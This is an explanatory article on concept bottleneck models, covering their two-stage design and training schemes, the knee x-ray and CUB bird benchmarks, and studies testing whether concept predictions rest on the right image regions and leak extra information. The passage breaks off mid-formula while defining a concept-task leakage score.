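# Whether concept bottleneck models use their intended concepts and match how people understand the task

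## How a concept bottleneck model works and what is claimed for it

A concept bottleneck model is a neural network that computes its answer in two stages. It first predicts which of a fixed list of features are present in an input, such as whether a bird in a photograph has a striped chest or a white throat. It then computes its answer, the bird's species, from those predictions alone. Researchers call these features concepts, and people choose and name them before training. An ordinary image classifier computes the species from pixels through a long series of unnamed internal values, so anyone who wants a reason for its answer has to reconstruct one afterwards. In a concept bottleneck model, a user can see the predicted concepts, which are candidate reasons for the answer, and can change one to see how that affects the answer.

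In 2009 two research groups built systems of this kind for recognising faces and animals, but networks trained to predict the answer directly were soon more accurate. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived the idea with modern networks. Its opening example is a radiologist who grades knee arthritis with the help of a model. She might want to know whether the model classified the joint space as too narrow, or she might tell it that the x-ray shows a bone spur and see whether the grade changes.

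People often assume that a concept bottleneck model uses its named concepts to make predictions, and that it uses them as people would. The first assumption can be true without the second, since a model could rely on exactly the intended concepts and still weigh them in a way that no radiologist would recognise.

### The two parts and how they learn

Write *x* for the input, *c* for the true values of *k* concepts and *y* for the correct answer. The concept encoder *g* turns the input into *k* numbers, one per concept. The label predictor *f* turns those numbers into the answer. The whole model is

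ŷ = f(g(x)).

Converting an existing network takes little work. Koh and colleagues resized one layer to have one unit for each concept and added a training penalty for mismatches between each unit and its concept. Preparing the data takes more work, because every training example needs an annotation for each concept as well as for the answer. Once trained, the model needs only the input to make a prediction.

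Let T be the loss on the answer (how far the prediction is from *y*) and C the loss summed over all *k* concepts. Koh and colleagues compared three training schemes.

In independent training, the encoder and the label predictor learn separately. The encoder minimises C(g(x), c) and the label predictor minimises T(f(c), y), so the label predictor learns from the true concepts. When the model is used, the label predictor receives the encoder's predictions instead, which contain errors absent from its training data. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) states that this scheme keeps the concepts closest to their human meaning, and that its drawback is the mismatch between training and use.

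Sequential training removes the mismatch. The encoder learns first, as before, and the label predictor then learns from the encoder's outputs by minimising T(f(g(x)), y) with *g* held fixed. The label predictor can therefore adapt to concepts that the encoder predicts badly.

Joint training adjusts both parts at once, on a weighted sum:

T(f(g(x)), y) + λ · C(g(x), c).

The weight λ sets how strongly training penalizes departures from the concept annotations. As λ approaches zero, the annotations stop affecting training and the model becomes an ordinary network. As λ grows without limit, the scheme approaches sequential training. At values in between, errors in the final prediction also train the encoder and can change the concept values. Koh and colleagues describe this as refining the model's version of the concepts to improve its predictions, but it also means that training can reward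 the encoder for putting something other than the concept into the concept value.

The form of the numbers passed from *g* to *f* also affects accuracy. For a yes-or-no concept, the encoder produces a raw score, the logit, which a logistic function converts into a probability between 0 and 1. A model with soft concepts passes on the score or the probability. A model with hard concepts passes on only "present" or "absent", usually by the rule in *CB-SLICE* (2026) that a concept is present if its probability is at least 0.5. In the bird models of Koh and colleagues that used sequential or joint training, the label predictor received logits, which have no upper or lower limit. When they gave a joint model's label predictor probabilities instead, its error on bird species rose from 19.9% to 22.4%, and they suspected that the logistic function made training harder. Hard concepts often reduce accuracy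 as well. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) attributes the loss to information that soft probabilities carry and rounding discards. Some of that information may be legitimate doubt about a concept, such as when a wing is blurred, and some may be unrelated to the concept.

A later variant, the concept embedding model, passes on a whole vector for each concept, which leaves still more room.

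### Knee x-rays and birds

Koh and colleagues tested the design on two tasks, and people annotated the concepts in a different way for each. Much of the later evidence depends on that difference.

The knee x-rays come from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a study of people who had osteoarthritis of the knee or were at risk of it. The data cover 4,172 patients and 36,369 observations, each of one knee at one visit. The model predicts the Kellgren-Lawrence grade, radiologists' standard measure of severity. The grade runs from 0 to 4, but Koh and colleagues merged the lowest two levels to get a scale from 0 to 3. They also dropped eight of 18 clinical concepts that were each absent from at least 95% of the training data. The remaining ten are bone spurs at four sites, sclerosis (hardened bone) at the same four sites, and narrowing of the joint space on each side of the knee.

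These concepts suit the task because radiologists use them to define the grade. In the PhenX Toolkit's version of the scale, for example, grade 2 means definite bone spurs and definite narrowing of the joint space. (The Toolkit is a collection of research measurement protocols.) Radiologists also annotated the concepts separately for each image, so two knees with the same grade can have different concept values. One weakness of the annotations is that only one reader assessed each concept other than joint space, while two assessed joint space and the grade. Another is that nobody assessed those other concepts if a patient's knees never reached grade 2, and the researchers who prepared the data entered zeros instead. For those patients, the grade in effect determined most of the concept values, which is why Koh and colleagues had to merge the two lowest grades.

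The birds come from the Caltech-UCSD Birds dataset, usually called CUB. Its technical report, *CUB 200 2011*, describes 11,788 Flickr photographs of 200 species, with 312 yes-or-no attributes in 28 groups (belly colour has 15 options). A single crowdworker, not a bird expert, annotated the attributes of each photograph. The results were noisy. For example, one worker would call a belly red where another called it rufous, a reddish brown.

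Koh and colleagues cleaned the labels by majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crow photographs had the label "black wings", they gave that label to every crow photograph. They then kept the attributes that at least ten species had after the vote, which left 112. They acknowledged that there are exceptions, because some photographs hide the part in question, and males, females and young birds of one species can look different.

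Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) measured how rough this approximation is in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*. The species-level labels matched the crowdworkers' judgements on about 82% of all image-concept pairs, and on only about 84% of those where the workers had marked their judgement as certain. Some species-level labels give a leg colour for a photograph in which no legs are visible. In other cases, the vote removed a plumage that appears in only a minority of the photographs. The crowdworkers also made mistakes, such as describing a bird's tail when the photograph shows only its head.

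Majority voting removes noise, but it also gives every photograph of a species the same concept values, which matters more. Since the species now determines the concepts, an encoder that recognises the species by any cue, including its outline or habitat, can in principle get every concept right. Training encourages this, because an encoder that reports only what is visible is penalised when a photograph hides the beak but the label is still "curved beak". Saralajew and colleagues reason that an encoder faithful to each image would agree with the species-level labels about 82% of the time, and that accuracies well above this must draw on cues to the species. The threshold is probably somewhat too low, because crowdworkers' errors reduce it, but the argument is broadly sound. The x-ray labels leave less room for this shortcut, but CUB has become the standard benchmark for these models.

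### Accuracy against a standard network

For comparison, Koh and colleagues trained a standard network with the same architecture but without the concept loss. This network has no concept outputs, so they used linear probes to measure what it encodes about the concepts. These probes are linear models trained to predict each concept from the network's internal activations. The x-ray columns give root mean square error, a measure of typical error size that gives large errors extra weight, and the bird columns give the share of wrong predictions.

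| Training | X-ray grade (0 to 3) | X-ray concepts | Bird species | Bird concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.529 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.527 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.543 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Standard network | 0.441 | 0.680 (probe) | 17.5% | 9.3% (probe) |

On the x-rays, the bottleneck did not make predictions worse, and the sequential and joint models did slightly better than the standard network. They also needed less training data. With about a quarter of the data, the sequential model matched the standard network trained on all of it. On the birds, independent and sequential training lowered accuracy by more than six percentage points. Joint training, with λ = 0.01, recovered most of that loss, but the concept error fell only from 3.4% to 3.1%, so the better species predictions can owe little to more accurate yes-or-no concept predictions.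 They may come from concept values that suit the label predictor better, though the accuracies alone do not show what made those values suit it.

The x-ray concepts are on a standardised scale, so a concept error of 0.53 is about half a standard deviation. For the birds, an error of 3.4% across 112 concepts means nearly four wrong per photograph. Koh and colleagues report that absent labels outnumber present ones by about nine to one on average, so a model that always predicted "absent" would be wrong only about a tenth of the time. They also report the F1 score, which gives no credit for correctly predicted absences. It was 0.92 for the bottleneck models and 0.77 for the probes, so the encoders had learned much more than to predict "absent" every time.

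Why should a detour through concepts help at all? Koh and colleagues analysed a simple case in which the concepts are a noisy linear function of *d* input variables and the answer is a noisy linear function of the concepts. They compared independent training with a direct regression from input to answer. As the number of training examples grows, the ratio of the two models' excess errors (the error beyond what noise makes unavoidable) is at most

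(k/d · σ²_Y + σ²_C) / (σ²_Y + σ²_C),

where σ²_C is the noise in the concepts and σ²_Y the noise in the answer. With ten concepts, a thousand input variables and concept noise a tenth of the answer's, the bound is 0.1: the bottleneck model has at most a tenth of the excess error. The calculation assumes that the concepts contain everything the answer depends on, apart from noise. Knee grades come close to that assumption. Bird species, with 112 crowdsourced attributes, may not.

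### What the architecture guarantees

By construction, the input can affect the answer only through the *k* numbers in the middle. Two photographs that produce the same 112 numbers therefore get the same species, however different they look. A user can also overwrite a number, which researchers call an intervention, and compute exactly what the model would then answer. Networks that predict concepts only as an extra output do not have this restriction on the input. Koh and colleagues also trained one of these, and its species error of 16.2% was the lowest of the models they compared. However, editing its concept predictions does not change its answer.

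The narrow layer constrains the network less than the word "bottleneck" suggests. The standard network in the table has the same layer, with ten units for the x-rays and 112 for the birds, but is trained without a concept loss. Removing the layer from that network barely changed the error, which went from 0.441 to 0.443 on the x-rays and from 17.5% to 17.3% on the birds. Ten numbers with no assigned concepts were therefore enough for the x-ray task. Any link between the numbers and their named concepts must come from the concept loss, which only trains each number to predict its annotation.

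Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, describe the gap using information theory. Training makes each value sufficient, meaning that one can recover the concept from it, but does not make it minimal, meaning that it contains nothing else. In the extreme case, a single value could encode the entire input and still meet the training objective. In a milder case, the encoder might give "striped chest" a score of 2.1 for one species of sparrow and 2.9 for another. Both scores mean "present", so concept accuracy counts both as correct, but the label predictor can use the difference to tell the species apart.

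Rounding each concept prediction to yes or no prevents the model from passing extra information through intermediate values. The model can still pass extra information through the combination of yes-or-no values, since eight are enough to distinguish 200 species and the bird model passes on 112.

Koh and colleagues said that the validity of interventions depends on how well predicted concepts align with true ones. They proposed concept accuracy as an estimate of that alignment, but warned that a model can score well on a skewed validation set by relying on spurious correlations. Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, consider concept accuracy insufficient in principle because it does not capture information that leaks from one concept's value into another's.

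### Four parts of the claim

Koh and colleagues concluded that these models let practitioners reason about them in familiar terms and make collaboration between people and models more effective. They supported the second claim with a simulation in which a program replaced predicted concepts with annotated ones and the answers mostly improved. No person took part, an objection Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) raised in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*. Koh and colleagues had themselves written that a definite demonstration would need human studies. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) describes the models as "interpretable-by-design" and reports a still common assumption that visible, editable concepts foster appropriate reliance, because users can spot a wrongly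 detected concept and check how much the answer depends on it.

For a person to understand the model's decision through its concepts, four conditions must be met, and each can fail while the other three hold. Saralajew and colleagues distinguish two failures, both of which concern the concept values: the label predictor may draw on information that the concepts do not express, and the concept scores may come from parts of the image that no person would take as evidence. Even if the concept values are sound, the label predictor must also use them, and the way it uses them must fit the person's own view of the task.

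First, the model has to predict each concept from the right evidence, a property known as grounding. A prediction of "curved beak" should depend on the beak. If it depends on the plumage of species that happen to have curved beaks, it will often be correct but still misleading. Saralajew and colleagues point out that this also affects corrections, because the label predictor has learned to use the concept's value as evidence about the species. When a user inspects the beak and changes the value, the label predictor doesn't use the new value as a description of the beak.

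A concept value should also contain only the information in the true concept. Any extra information it contains about the answer or other concepts is called leakage. Leakage can occur even when grounding is good. For example, an encoder could compute its "striped chest" score from the chest alone, and the score could still vary with the width of the stripes, which is not part of the concept.

The label predictor also has to use each concept in a way that fits its meaning. Suppose bone spurs at two sites nearly always appear together. A label predictor could put all its weight on one site and ignore the other, or even treat the second as a sign of health, and lose almost no accuracy. Koh and colleagues give a subtler case, in which swelling might accompany severe arthritis without causing it, and a model can still predict better by using it. Whether that counts as misuse depends on the user's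 purpose, since it is harmless for grading the arthritis but misleading for choosing a treatment.

The last part requires the model's use of the concepts to match a particular person's understanding of the task, and people differ. Marconato and colleagues note that a doctor and a patient need explanations that use different concepts, and that an annotated concept can have a familiar name but not mean what a given user takes it to mean. A match can also be misleading, because the label predictor's weights may agree perfectly with a birder's opinion of which features matter while the encoder reads half of those features from the wrong part of the bird.

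Whether the network relies on its intended concepts depends on grounding, freedom from leakage and warranted use. Testing the network can in principle settle this. Judging whether its use of the concepts matches a person's understanding also requires evidence about the person.

### What a person believes about the task and about the system

In psychology, a mental model is the knowledge people use to describe, explain and predict the world around them. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (2022), a review, uses a distinction from research on human teams between a task model, which covers what is to be done, and an equipment model, which covers the technical systems involved and how they work. For a concept bottleneck model, a person's task model consists of their beliefs about which features decide the answer and how. Their mental model of the system consists of their beliefs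 about how the AI behaves. *Measuring User's Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines this model as including beliefs about the boundaries of the AI's errors.

A person can have an accurate mental model of the system but a task model that conflicts with what the system does, or the reverse. For example, a radiologist may believe that joint space matters more than bone spurs but know from long use that the model gives bone spurs more weight. A trainee may weigh the signs exactly as the model does but not know that it misreads blurred films.

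Studies do not always distinguish between these. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* complain that researchers use "mental model" interchangeably with related ideas such as folk theories, and that they elicit mental models through interviews, prediction tests or drawings, which each assume something different about what a mental model is. The 2022 review adds that a researcher only obtains a model of someone's mental model, and that most authors prefer to measure the expectations it produces.

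A simpler measure is label agreement, the share of cases in which a person gives the same answer as the model. Furby and colleagues call it human-machine alignment and interpret it mainly as a sign of trust. A person may reach the model's answer for the same reasons, for different reasons, or by deferring to the model, and label agreement does not distinguish between these cases.

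## Whether concept predictions rest on the right part of the input

A model can predict a concept correctly without using the part of the image that shows it. Huang, Song and colleagues (2024) give an example from the CUB bird dataset in *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models*. A standard concept bottleneck model gave a probability of 86.4% that the bird in one photograph had a grey forehead. When the researchers removed the bird's head from the picture, the probability fell only to 82.7%, so the prediction must have rested mostly on something other than the forehead.

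Concept accuracy only compares predictions with annotations, so it cannot show whether a prediction depends on the right part of the input. Tests for this either trace a concept value back to the pixels that produced it, or alter part of the image and measure how the value changes.

### Tracing a concept value back to pixels

An attribution map gives each pixel a number for its contribution to one output of a network, here a concept value. Most methods start from the gradient, which measures how much the concept value would change if the pixel changed slightly. Input×Gradient multiplies the gradient by the pixel's own value. Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a neutral image, such as a black one, to the real one. Grad-CAM uses the network's last layer of image features, which still correspond to rough positions in the image. It weights each feature by its effect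 on the concept value, sums them and enlarges the result to the photograph's size, which gives a smooth heat map with little detail. Guided Grad-CAM sharpens that heat map by multiplying it by a pixel-level gradient map.

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues reported the first such finding in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021). They drew attribution maps for bird models like those of Koh and colleagues, using photographs whose concepts the models had predicted correctly. For "wing pattern", the maps covered the whole bird. For "leg colour", none of their three gradient-based methods highlighted the leg. Independent training did not help, which makes sense because the encoder still learned from labels that are identical for every photograph of a species. They concluded that the concepts matched nothing meaningful in the image. A few printed maps are too little evidence for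 such a broad claim, and they also suspected that existing attribution methods might be unsuitable for these models.

Huang and colleagues replaced visual inspection with a score. They first cropped every photograph to the bird, so that small birds would not distort the result. For each concept and photograph, they then computed a map with a refined version of Grad-CAM and drew a box of 90 by 90 pixels around its highest point. The prediction passed if the annotated location of the concept's body part lay inside the box. The concept trustworthiness score is the share of photographs that pass, averaged over concepts.

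Standard concept bottleneck models scored between 11.7% and 26.2% with eight image networks. A box placed at random would pass about 16% of the time, because the box covers about that share of an image 224 pixels wide, the usual size for these networks. The three transformer networks scored below this chance level, and one of them had the best species accuracy of the eight (81.5%).

The energy pointing game uses the whole map instead of its highest point. Write A⁺(p) for the attribution at pixel *p*, with negative values set to zero, and let M(p) be 1 if the pixel belongs to the annotated region for the concept and 0 otherwise. The score is

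EPG = Σ M(p) · A⁺(p) / Σ A⁺(p),

where both sums run over all pixels. It is the share of positive attribution that falls on the right region. If a wing covers 10% of a photograph and 60% of the attribution for "wing colour" lies on it, the score is 0.6. A map spread evenly over the photograph would score 0.1, so a score means little without the size of the region.

### Changing the image

Attribution maps are indirect evidence because each method defines a contribution differently. A more direct test is to change something in the input that should not affect a concept and check whether the concept's predicted value changes.

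Koh and colleagues cut the birds out of the CUB photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, using a different, randomly chosen kind of place for each species. For testing, they reassigned the places, so that a cuckoo shown only on forest paths during training now appeared in a coffee shop. The standard network misidentified the species in 62.7% of these images, and the concept bottleneck models did so in 48% to 50%. They presented this as an advantage of the design, explaining that several species share each concept, so each concept appears against several backgrounds during training.

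Concept errors on the birds pasted into new scenes were 6.9% to 7.2%, about twice the 3.1% to 3.4% on the original photographs, although the birds themselves had not changed. Some of the increase may come from the pasting rather than the new scenes, but a doubling suggests that the encoders had learned to use the scenery as a cue to the bird's features.

A model that predicts tail colour from the breast would pass this test, because the breast is still there. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2024) tests for this by blacking out parts of the image. For each concept, it compares the effect of hiding the relevant part with that of hiding an unrelated part. In a well-grounded model, the first effect should be large and the second close to zero. On CUB, hiding the relevant part changed the concept's predicted probability by 0.113 on average,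 compared with 0.107 for an unrelated part. For example, covering a bird's tail did not change the predicted tail colour. On COCO, a collection of everyday scenes in which the concepts were objects such as bowls, the effects were 0.144 and 0.095, a larger but still modest difference.

Raman and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated the bird test with patches of the average colour instead of black. This makes it less likely that the network was reacting to the unnatural look of a black patch. Such a reaction also can't explain why hiding the right part has so little effect.

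They also built a simple dataset in which each position in the picture independently holds a triangle or a square. The standard model responded to masking as it should. Hiding the relevant shape moved the concept value by 0.500, from near certainty to a guess, while hiding another shape moved it by only 0.052. They then left the relevant shape untouched and searched for the changes elsewhere that most moved the concept value. In the same seven-layer model, these changes moved it across its whole range, from 0 to 1. The effect was smaller in shallower networks, but the average shift was at least 0.4 at every depth they tried.

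These two results are compatible because masking measures what a prediction normally depends on, while the search measures the worst case. A radiologist who wants to know why the model reported a bone spur mostly needs the masking result. The search result matters if someone might tamper with the images.

### Swapping a single attribute

Masking only removes evidence, so it does not test whether the model would notice a different feature in the same place. That test requires an image of, say, a blue jay with a yellow crown. Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025) generated such images in *SUB*.

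When asked for a blue jay with a yellow crown, image generators usually draw an ordinary blue jay. Bader and colleagues therefore generated two images together from the same random noise, one of a blue jay with a yellow crown and one of a generic bird with a yellow crown. The generator removes noise in many small steps. At each step, they averaged its predictions for the two images wherever these were similar, so that the second image steered the first towards the yellow crown. They gradually reduced this influence so that the blue jay kept its other features, and discarded the second image at the end.

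The researchers kept only the 33 species that a separate bird classifier recognised every time in generated images, and started with 45 attributes that an automatic question-answering model could identify reliably. For each pairing of species and attribute, they generated 500 images and kept the 50 in which the question-answering model was most confident of the new attribute. Human annotators then judged 40 images per attribute, and the researchers kept an attribute only if the annotators found it clearly present in at least 90% of its images. They also dropped pairings in which too much else about the bird had changed. This left 38,400 images covering 768 pairings.

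Bader and colleagues showed a concept bottleneck model a blue jay with a yellow crown, and it predicted exactly the concept values of an ordinary blue jay, including a blue crown. They infer that the model finds the most similar species from training and outputs that species' list of concepts. Koh and colleagues had tested their models only on species that also appeared in training, and for those species this strategy gives the same answers as looking at each feature.

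### What CBM-Bench found

In *CBM-Bench*, Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026) applied several tests to the same models, so accuracy and grounding can be compared directly. They trained six models on annotated concepts, all with the same image network, and averaged each result over three training runs.

Three of the models pass on soft concepts. These are the standard model of Koh and colleagues, the concept embedding model (CEM), which passes on a vector for each concept, and the minimal model (MCBM) of Almudévar and colleagues, which trains each value to contain only information about its concept. The other three pass on hard concepts. The autoregressive model (AR-CBM) predicts the concepts one at a time, using earlier ones to predict later ones. The stochastic model (SCBM) learns which concepts tend to occur together and has two versions. SCBM-G uses one pattern for all images, while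 SCBM-A computes a pattern for each image.

CBM-Bench uses three datasets: CUB, PartImageNet and a subset of Pascal-Part. PartImageNet has 40 concepts, such as "reptile foot", and 158 classes of animals and objects. The Pascal-Part subset has one object per picture, 89 part concepts and 20 classes. The table shows the share of concept predictions and the share of final answers that are correct.

| Model | CUB: concepts / answers | PartImageNet: concepts / answers | Pascal-Part: concepts / answers |
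|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (soft) | 95% / 70% | 99% / 71% | 96% / 80% |
| CEM (soft) | 96% / 73% | 98% / 75% | 96% / 81% |
| MCBM (soft) | 72% / 74% | 98% / 72% | 77% / 83% |
| AR-CBM (hard) | 96% / 72% | 98% / 9% | 97% / 58% |
| SCBM-A (hard) | 96% / 73% | 98% / 10% | 96% / 70% |
| SCBM-G (hard) | 96% / 73% | 98% / 10% | 96% / 52% |
| Network without concepts | – / 73% | – / 77% | – / 89% |

Every model except MCBM predicted at least 95% of the concepts correctly. MCBM predicted 72% correctly on CUB, which is lower than it would get by always predicting "absent". The hard models fail to classify PartImageNet because 40 parts do not distinguish 158 classes.

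These accuracies did not hold on the images with a swapped attribute. Alshami and colleagues measured how often the models trained on CUB detected the inserted attribute and how often they correctly rejected the removed one. The six models detected the inserted attribute in only 28% to 34% of cases and correctly rejected the removed attribute in 50% to 61%.

The paper describes the detection rates as below random chance, meaning a coin toss. That comparison is a little harsh, because most concepts are absent from most birds and a conservative model would rarely predict "present". The sum of the two scores is more informative. It would be 200% for a model that read every attribute correctly from the image, 0% for one that always predicted the original species' attributes, and about 100% for one that predicted "present" at a fixed rate regardless of the image. The six models' sums are between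 82% and 92%. Their errors therefore lean towards the original species, as Bader and colleagues' explanation predicts, but the models do not always predict that species' attributes.

Increasing the weight of the concept loss did not solve the problem either. When Alshami and colleagues did this, most models detected more of the inserted attributes but rejected fewer of the removed ones.

### How much the attribution method matters

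CBM-Bench also reports energy pointing game scores. With Grad-CAM, the hard models scored around 40% on CUB, 16% on PartImageNet and 5% on Pascal-Part. Alshami and colleagues then repeated the measurement with two other attribution methods. The table gives the range of the six models' average scores. The column for an even map approximates the score of a map that is the same everywhere. It is the average size of the annotated parts, calculated from the sizes that CBM-Bench lists for the training images.

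| Dataset | Even map | Grad-CAM | Guided Grad-CAM | Input×Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | – | 26–40% | 53–68% | 22–29% |
| PartImageNet | 7% | 11–17% | 20–23% | 11–12% |
| Pascal-Part | 5% | 6–7% | 8–10% | 5–6% |

On CUB, the choice of method matters more than the choice of model. The standard model scores 22%, 28% or 65%, depending on which method is used to draw the map. The ranking of the models also changes, with MCBM last under Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM but tied for first under Input×Gradient. Rank correlation measures how closely two methods agree on the ranking, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. On CUB, it is 0.54 between Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM, and −0.03 between either of them and Input×Gradient. On Pascal-Part, the first two methods agree almost perfectly (0.94), while Input×Gradient tends towards the opposite ranking. These correlations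 are rough because they cover only six models, but the methods disagree too much for the score to show which model is best grounded.

The CUB scores are also hard to interpret because the dataset outlines whole birds but marks their parts only with single points. The region sizes that CBM-Bench lists for CUB are those of whole birds. If the scores are also based on whole birds, even 68% would not show that the model predicts wing colour from the wing.

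The low scores on Pascal-Part are partly due to Grad-CAM's coarse resolution. Eyes, one of the dataset's parts, cover about 0.3% of the picture on average, while each cell in the 7 by 7 grid that Grad-CAM starts from in these networks covers about 2%. A model that used only the eye could therefore score no more than about 15%. Input×Gradient does not have this limit, but its scores are no better.

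PartImageNet gives the clearest evidence because its parts are larger. All three methods put 1.5 to 3 times as much attribution on the right part as a map spread evenly over the whole image would. However, the dataset divides 11 kinds of object into 40 parts, so a map spread evenly over only the object would put an average of about 11/40, or 28%, of its attribution on the right part. Every model scores below that with every method. The maps therefore spill into the background and don't show that the models single out individual parts.

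Another measure in CBM-Bench supports the same conclusion. It uses a separate vision network to compare the regions that maps highlight for the same concept in different pictures. On a scale where 100% means identical, the models scored 46% to 52% on CUB and 34% to 45% on the other two datasets. Alshami and colleagues think the maps probably highlight something too broad consistently, such as the whole animal or its surroundings.

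The maps suggest that grounding is weak on the part datasets, but they can't show how weak it is or which model is best. The evidence from changed images is stronger because it doesn't depend on an attribution method. Hard concepts made no clear difference in either kind of test, although they nearly eliminated leakage in the same benchmark.

### Why recognising the species is enough

Concept training rewards correct concept values but doesn't specify which part of the input they should be based on. In CUB, every photograph of a species has the same concept labels, so a model can predict them all correctly by recognising the species.

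The same thing can happen without species-level labels, as long as some concepts predict others. Raman and colleagues proved a bound on how well this can work. Suppose a model knows some concepts perfectly and has to predict another one, such as tail colour. Call a known concept value a clue if tail colour takes one particular value at least 1 − α of the time when the clue is present. Suppose there are *s* such clues, each present in at least a share β of the images. Then some predictor that uses only the known concepts, and never looks at the tail, has an error of at most

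α + (1 − β)^s.

The second term is the chance that no clue is present, if the clues occur independently. With ten clues, each present in 30% of images and 98% reliable, the error bound is 0.02 + 0.7¹⁰, or about 5%, which matches the concept error rate in CBM-Bench. The theorem shows that such a predictor exists, not that training will find it, but the experiments with masked and altered birds suggest that training often finds something similar.

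If correlated concepts are the cause, training on more varied combinations of concepts should help. Raman and colleagues tested this by training models on between 25% and 100% of the combinations in a dataset. They then measured how far a model's predictions for a concept could differ between two images with the same true value for that concept. The difference shrank as the variety of combinations increased, on the synthetic shapes, CUB and COCO. But removing combinations also removed training images, so part of the improvement may come from having more data.

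### Whether better annotation fixes it

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024) argued in *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* that earlier studies had blamed the model for a fault in the CUB labels. They varied only the data and kept the architecture and training methods unchanged.

Their main dataset consists of synthetic pictures of three playing cards. The concepts are the cards, such as "four of clubs", and the answer is the rank of the hand in three-card poker. Every card labelled as present is visible, so the annotations contain no errors. In one version, they drew the three cards at random from the full pack. In another, they chose hands so that all hand ranks were equally common, which makes some cards appear together more often. A third version imitates CUB's species-level labels. It uses only 11 cards, and each hand rank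 always consists of the same three cards, so a straight flush is always the two, three and four of hearts.

Concept accuracy was above 99.9% in all three versions. To test whether each concept's score depended on the right card, Furby and colleagues used an attribution method that passes the score back through the network layer by layer. They then measured the share of the positive attribution on the three cards that fell on the right one. A model that could not tell the cards apart would get about a third. In the first two versions, most concepts scored between 70% and 80%. A network trained without the concept loss scored 30% to 40%.

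The version with fixed hands had the highest concept accuracy of the three, but most of its concepts scored poorly. The model did locate the four of clubs and the four of spades correctly, which supports the explanation, because each belongs to two different hands and so appears with different cards. The two and the four of hearts always appear together, so the model can't learn from the labels which is which. A high score can also be misleading, since the five of clubs scored well but the model also used that card to predict the five of diamonds and the ten of hearts.

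This is good evidence that a standard concept bottleneck model can learn well-grounded concepts, but the task is close to the easiest possible case because the cards have sharp symbols, never overlap and are labelled without error.

Furby and colleagues also tested models on chest x-rays from CheXpert, a collection of more than 224,000 images, with 13 findings such as fractures and enlarged hearts as concepts. Software extracted the training labels from radiologists' reports, and the researchers counted uncertain findings as present. They compared models trained on these individual labels with models trained on subsets in which the same few findings always occurred together. They used radiologists' outlines of the findings as the correct regions.

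With individual labels, the maps differed between findings and often fell within the outlines, whereas with fixed combinations they highlighted much the same area for every finding. But even the best-grounded findings had less than 40% of their positive attribution inside the outline, and for some, such as lung opacity, the fixed combinations scored higher than the individual labels. Furby and colleagues explain this by overlap, since a model that uses one area for everything gets a high score for any finding located there. Concept accuracy was only about 75%, so noisy labels and difficult images probably limited the models as well.

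They recommend annotating each image separately, labelling a concept as present only where it is visible, and collecting varied combinations of concepts. Separate annotation may not be enough without the other two. Bader and colleagues report that models trained on labels for individual bird photographs also failed to detect swapped attributes reliably. Crowdworkers made many mistakes in those labels, and birds of one species share most of their features however they are annotated. The knee x-rays may be a better test, because radiologists recorded bone spurs separately at four sites, but none of these studies scored grounding on them.

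When researchers cannot change the data, a different architecture can help. Huang and colleagues suspected that standard networks mix up the parts of a bird because they average the image features over all positions before predicting the concepts. Their network instead keeps the features at each position separate and compares them with learned part templates. Further training terms keep the features aligned with the image and push concepts about the same body part to use the same region. This method requires knowing which concepts describe the same part, but not where the parts are in each photograph.

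The new model's trustworthiness scores were between 42% and 71%, and it classified species slightly better than the standard model on all eight networks. The scores are not strictly comparable, because the new model's maps come from its own templates rather than from Grad-CAM. Huang and colleagues therefore also erased the relevant body part from the photographs. Before the erasure, the full model predicted concepts about as accurately as a version without the extra training terms. After it, the full model's accuracy fell much further than the other version's, as expected if its predictions had depended on the erased part.

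## What concept values carry besides the concept

An encoder can predict every concept correctly and still pass on other information. Suppose a bird belongs to a certain species if it has both a striped chest and a long tail. Annotators labelled only the striped chest, so it is the concept *c* and the long tail is an unlabelled feature *u*. Each appears in half of the photographs, independently of the other. The model's only concept is *c*, and its encoder has learned to produce the following values.

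| Striped chest (*c*) | Long tail (*u*) | Share of photographs | Concept value | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| present | present | 1/4 | 0.9 | 1 |
| present | absent | 1/4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| absent | either | 1/2 | 0.1 | 0 |

With the usual threshold of 0.5, concept accuracy is 100%. A label predictor that outputs 1 whenever the concept value is above 0.75 is also always right. Knowing only whether the chest has stripes would allow an accuracy of at most 75%, because the label is always 0 without stripes but equally likely to be 0 or 1 with them. The other 25 percentage points come from the difference between 0.9 and 0.6, which depends only on the tail.

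Every bird with the value 0.6 has stripes, and the lower value indicates a short tail. A user would probably read 0.6 as doubt about the stripes, but if it were a calibrated probability, only about six in ten birds with that value would have them.

### Putting a number on leakage

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of leakage and gives a score for each. Concept-task leakage is extra information about the answer, and inter-concept leakage is extra information about other concepts. The scores use two quantities from information theory, both measured in bits. The entropy H(y) is the uncertainty about *y* before one knows anything else. The mutual information I(a; y) is how much knowing *a* reduces that uncertainty.

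Write ĉᵢ for the predicted value of concept *i* and cᵢ for its true value. In the form that Alshami and colleagues use in CBM-Bench, the concept-task leakage of that concept is

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y)).

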